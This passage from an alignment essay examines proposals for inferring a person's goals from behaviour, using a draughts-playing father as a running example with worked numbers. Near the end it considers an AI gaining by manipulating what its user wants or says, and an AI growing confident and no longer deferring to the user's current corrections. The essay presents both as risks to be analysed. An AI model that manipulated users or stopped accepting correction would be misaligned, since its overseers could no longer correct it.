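g′(π) = highest value, over all U and M, of log(1 / P(a random policy does at least as well as π)) − K(U, M)

M is a universal computer, and the choice of M determines what the agent expects of the world before it has learned anything. Kosoy slightly prefers a version in which the first term is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as π. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a related approach by Orseau and colleagues (2018), who also favoured simple goals but assumed that an agent takes the best action except for an occasional random one. They compared this hypothesis with the possibility that the system is "just a device".

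Much depends on what "random" means. Suppose the father faces 1,000 positions with two possible moves in each, and makes the move that serves his aims in 900 of them. Someone tossing coins would do at least as well with probability about 2⁻⁵³⁵, and would achieve the contrived goal of making exactly the father's moves with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But the contrived goal takes about 465 more bits to describe, because the description must list which 100 moves were slips. This roughly cancels the difference in probability, so the two goals come out about equal.

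Kosoy avoids this by drawing random programs instead of random moves, with shorter programs more likely to be drawn. A program that reproduces all of the father's moves is about as long as the description of the contrived goal, so the two terms cancel and the goal scores about zero.

An example with invented figures shows how her preferred version applies to the father. Suppose the shortest program for everything he does takes 10,000 bits, his sensible goals take 300 bits, and a program needs 4,000 bits to serve those goals as well as he does.

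| Account | Length of the goal | Shortest program that does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 300 | 4,000 | 3,700 |
| Indifferent | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | 10,000 | 10 | −9,990 |
| Sign-flipped | 300 | 10 | −290 |

These figures depend on a measure of length that also counts computing time. Otherwise a short program could play draughts perfectly by searching every line of play, and the sensible goal would score much less. Kosoy expects to replace her current measure with one suited to agents with limited computing power.

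The rule excludes all four strange accounts by a wide margin, for two reasons. It counts the length of the goal but not the length of the planner, so the sensible account need not describe the father's many mistakes. It also assumes that he is good at getting what he wants. A mirror-image rule that favours simple goals at which a person does far worse than a random policy would be just as short. It would give the sign-flipped goal the score of 3,700, and no move the father makes could count against it. Kosoy's rule is therefore a form of Davidson's charity. Unlike his, it refers only to success and not to opinions, so an algorithm could apply it without first knowing what people believe.

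A person with a bias is a harder test. Suppose first that the father looks only two moves ahead and falls for longer traps. Saying that he wants to fall for them requires an extra clause in his goal, which might take 50 bits. Nothing offsets those bits, because the simplest program that plays as well as he does would fall for the same traps anyway. The score drops to 3,650, which makes this goal 2⁵⁰ times less probable than the sensible one.

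Suppose he has a blind spot, unrelated to how far he looks ahead, for one kind of jump. A clause that he greatly enjoys losing men this way might take 30 bits, but a program that satisfied it would also need about 30 extra bits to give those men away. The score stays near 3,700, so the rule doesn't show whether the blind spot is a mistake or a wish. The same problem arises with the bidder in the chocolate auction, who names prices close to a number he has just heard.

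Kosoy expects her rule to infer an agent's goals exactly only in the limit of perfect goal-directedness. A helper could not improve on an agent in that limit, because the agent already acts as well as possible. With a less goal-directed agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel any improvement. She therefore suggests giving the helper some advantage over the person, such as more possible actions or faster hardware.

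Even a perfect agent may not have a unique goal. Kosoy conjectured that if two goals would lead AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, to follow the same policy, the goals must agree locally except for scale and a constant. She later marked the conjecture as false in that form, though other versions may be true.

Kosoy defends the rule by arguing that anyone who asks which AI we should build is already treating people as agents who choose according to their values. She compares this to the sun's centre of mass, a concept astrophysicists use without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. Her argument is a good reason to describe people as having goals at all. It also gives some support to the assumption of competence, since someone who failed at everything they wanted would hardly count as choosing according to their values. But this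 support comes from what we mean by a goal, and an observer could not have found it in the father's moves.

### Limited minds and evolution

*Resource rationality* is the principle that behaviour which looks irrational is often the best use of limited mental resources. The father who looks only two moves ahead, for instance, may be using his time sensibly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that people who give extreme events too much weight may be sampling possibilities efficiently, and that habits spare people from planning when time is short. Psychologists can also use the principle to decide which other biases to look for. This is an advantage over programming in a list of known biases, which will probably be incomplete.

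A small model shows what the principle adds. Suppose that the father wants to win, that the chance of his overlooking the jump after t seconds is e^(−t/10), that seeing it is worth s to him, and that each second of thought costs him c. He does best to choose the t that maximises

s × (1 − e^(−t/10)) − c × t

which is t = 10 × ln(s / (10c)). He should think longer when more is at stake. If he moves after 2 seconds, there is an 82 per cent chance that he overlooked the jump, but after 30 seconds the chance is only 5 per cent. Take an observer who thinks it equally likely that he wants to win or to lose, and who assumes that he would take just as long and be certain to leave the piece hanging if he wanted to lose. After the quick move, this observer will be 55 per cent confident that he wanted to lose, and after the slow one 95 per cent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly recommends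 giving more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer.

However, the formula contains only the ratio of s to c. A father who moves quickly may care little about winning, or he may care a great deal and find thinking exhausting. An observer has to know either s or c to work out the other.

Resource rationality excludes the anti-greedy and sign-flipped accounts by assuming that people use their minds to get what they want. It also counts against the indifferent account, since the father would have no reason to think for 30 seconds if he wanted nothing. The greedy account can survive, because a theorist can say that he wants to make exactly this move after exactly this pause. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes the same problem for a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges, and who might value that exact sequence of purchases. The paper proposes treating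 a goal as less plausible if evaluating it would take too much computation, but this does not exclude the shopper's goal, because a short list of purchases is easy to check. Resource rationality therefore needs a separate restriction on goals, such as Kosoy's penalty for length.

One possible argument for the principle is that brains use a lot of energy and natural selection tends to remove waste. Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether many biases were optimal in some range of ancestral environments. They accept that this could in theory tell us which planners people are likely to have, but think it would be extremely difficult to work out in practice. They also object that the idea works only if people want roughly what evolution selects for, and they are certain that people do not. For example, a couple might use contraception because they don't want children. Natural selection favours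 whatever leaves more descendants, so an observer who assumed the couple wanted more descendants would treat the contraception as a mistake, and a helpful program might then try to correct it.

Researchers can avoid the objection by assuming only that people pursue their goals efficiently, whatever those goals are. But evolution gives this version of the principle much less support, because a mind that is efficient at producing descendants may be inefficient at getting its owner what they want. A strong craving for sugar probably helped our ancestors survive, so it counts as efficient in the evolutionary sense. But it now stops many people from losing weight when they want to, which is hard to explain as efficient pursuit of their goals.

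Experiments can show which limits best predict people's choices, but a reversed planner with reversed goals would make the same predictions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the principle a more openly normative basis, treating it as an attempt to make sense of people as rational while leaving room for mistakes. Understood this way, the principle is a form of charity that allows for limited minds. The paper says only that such an assumption "may avoid" the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found. The blind spot is a reason for that caution, because someone would have to show which limited resource the father saves by overlooking one particular jump.

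### Values inferred from other values

People's behaviour reveals only a small part of what they value. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) notes that he would not like a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same. He infers this from other things that people value, such as their health. A purely statistical method would have trouble with such cases, and more trouble with catastrophes that have never happened.

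His proposal is that most values derive from more basic ones. Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu and believes that the vaccine will help. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that saw her get the injection might conclude only that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. If it represented why she wants the injection, it could also infer that she wants to avoid flu. In general, the value V of an outcome o is

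V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the other outcomes x that o affects

Here r(o) is what o is worth in itself. The impact of o on x is

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

with probabilities that represent the person's own beliefs. Suppose the father would slightly prefer to win, so that his daughter's winning is worth −10 to him in itself. He also wants her to keep playing, which is worth 100, while her giving up is worth 0. He thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it up if she wins today and a 60 per cent chance if she loses. Her winning is then worth −10 + 90 − 60 = 20 to him, so he has a reason to leave the piece hanging.

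The structure doesn't exclude a reversed account. Suppose he wants her to give up draughts, so that her continuing is worth −100, and believes that winning will bore her. If he thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of continuing after a win and a 90 per cent chance after a loss, her winning is worth −10 − 60 + 90 = 20, as before. Reversing all of his basic values without changing his beliefs reverses every value in the calculation, and the result is just as well structured. If the planner is reversed too, it would produce the same behaviour.

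De Font-Reaulx asks how an AI could extend its knowledge after it has correctly identified some of a person's values. He relies on other methods for that first step and doesn't try to solve it himself. His proposal matters for the regress because it could greatly reduce the outside information an algorithm needs. If someone supplied a few basic values and the algorithm knew what the person believed, it could work out many of the person's other values without a separate label for each.

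The same structure can help reveal mistakes. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a supermarket shelf. If an observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, the best explanation may be that he thought it was tuna. But people also have values that don't fit neatly with the rest, and an observer who relied too heavily on the structure would dismiss these as mistakes. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience to support the claim that people compute values from other values. That evidence can support the structure, but not the choice between the father's values and their reverse, since experimenters usually infer a subject's values from their choices.

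De Font-Reaulx's last example raises a different problem. A man smokes because he falsely believes that smoking does almost no harm, and he would stop if he knew better. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help the man get cigarettes.

### Endorsement on reflection

One possible answer is to let the smoker decide once he has learned the facts and thought about them. Under this principle, the right account of a person is the one they would accept on reflection. The principle is attractive because it relies on the person's own authority and needs no outside standard of rationality.

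It also suggests a test for biases. Kosoy observes that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and that learning about it changes how they behave unless the mistake is too minor to be worth correcting. We could explain anchoring to the bidder in the chocolate auction and see whether his bids change. If they do, he was probably biased, and if they don't, he may really enjoy naming a price close to the number. The test isn't perfect, because a smoker can know the facts, want to stop and still smoke, and a bidder might give up a harmless pleasure because the explanation embarrassed him.

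However, reflection may not lead to a single stable account. Let x be how deliberate the father's careless-looking move was, from 0 for a pure oversight to 1 for a gift. We tell him that it was deliberate to degree x, and he thinks it over and replies with his own estimate, F(x). He endorses the account if F(x) = x.

If he can answer only 0 or 1, there may be no such account. A contrary man would say that he simply missed the jump whenever we called it a gift, and that he meant it all along whenever we called it an oversight. If he can give any answer in between, and small changes in what we tell him make only small changes in his reply, at least one stable account must exist. But there may be several:

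| Kind of father | His reply | Accounts he endorses |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestible | F(x) = x | All of them |
| Easily carried away | F(x) = 3x² − 2x³ | 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| Steady | F(x) = 0.35 + 0.5x | Only 0.7 |

If we keep repeating the second father's answers back to him, he ends up at 1 when we first suggest 0.6 and at 0 when we first suggest 0.4. The steady father ends up at 0.7 whatever we suggest first. The first suggestion never affects the final answer if the difference between any two suggestions shrinks by at least some fixed proportion in the replies. Experimenters could test for this by giving people different first suggestions and checking whether their answers converge. Convergence is unlikely to be universal, since some people changed their minds about the Allais gambles when they heard an argument for the other side.

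The principle excludes all four strange accounts, because hardly anybody would endorse them, but only if people mean what they say. An observer without a theory of mind can't assume this. On the indifferent account, the father's protest that he does want things is just another noise. The well-meaning alien could follow the whole procedure and reach a stable answer, but she would use what he says in front of the family and ignore what he tells his wife. The father's authority can't settle anything until someone tells the observer which replies are sincere and what counts as reflection.

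### Asking and accepting correction

An AI may not need to settle on one account. It could keep several in mind, ask people when the difference matters, and let them correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) studied a formal version of this, now known as an *assistance game*. A person and a robot share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot can do better by learning from what the person does.

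Suppose a coach isn't sure whether the father wants to win or to let his daughter win, and thinks the two equally likely. Pointing out the jump is worth 10 to the father if he wants to win and −10 if he doesn't, while silence is worth 0. The coach can also ask him quietly, at a cost of 1, and point out the jump only if he says that he wants to win. If the father answers correctly with probability q, asking is worth

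½ × (10q − 10(1 − q)) − 1 = 10q − 6

Asking is better than silence if q, the chance that the father says what he really wants, is above 0.6. If q is 0.9, asking gains 3. If q is 0.1, because the father usually says the opposite of what he wants, a coach who takes him at his word loses 5. A coach who thinks 0.9 and 0.1 equally likely should expect to lose 1 by asking, since he can't learn anything from the answer about what the father wants. So a coach who can ask questions still needs a theory of mind. The 2016 work had part of one from the start, because it belongs to the research that, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, assumes that people approximately maximise a reward function.

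The coach's theory can be very rough, though. He needs to know that q is above 0.6, but whether it is 0.7 or 0.95 hardly matters. A rough theory may also be enough for learning from corrections. Suppose an AI starts 99 per cent sure of a wrong account of someone's goals. The person objects 30 per cent of the time when the AI acts on the wrong account, and would object 10 per cent of the time if it acted on the right one. Each objection multiplies the odds in favour of the right account by 3, and each silence multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. On average, the AI will reach even odds after about 30 occasions and be 99 per cent sure of the right account after about 60.

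The AI can misjudge how often people object when it is right and when it is wrong, as long as it knows which rate is higher. If it wrongly believes that people object to mistakes only 20 per cent of the time, it still reaches even odds, after about 37 occasions instead of 30. But if it believes that people object more often when it is right than when it is wrong, every objection makes it more confident of its mistake.

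This is the best reply to the worry that a slightly wrong planner can lead to badly wrong goals. An observer who misjudged the father's patience by 0.01 gave him the wrong advice about studying openings. If the father could see that the advice was wrong, he could reject it after one wasted evening, and the observer could learn from that. The reply depends on several conditions:

- The person has to notice the mistake.
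- The mistake must not do serious harm before anyone can correct it.
- The AI must have given the right account some probability to begin with.
- The AI must not be able to gain by changing what the person wants or says.

*PreDCA* tries to meet the last condition by having the AI serve the goals its user had just before the AI started running. Nothing the AI does afterwards can change those goals, so it would gain nothing by manipulating the user. But this leaves much less room for later correction, because the AI may become confident that it has identified the goals and stop deferring to what the user now says. Kosoy doubts that *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction, is easy to define or an especially natural concept, and she is relatively pessimistic about approaches that depend on it.

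Designers can make some corrections work even if the AI misinterprets them. The alien agreed with everyone who explained her mistake and then carried on as before, but a stop button that cuts off the power would work on a machine with the same misunderstanding. The button can only stop the machine, though. To do better when switched on again, the machine would need to work out what the person who pressed the button objected to.
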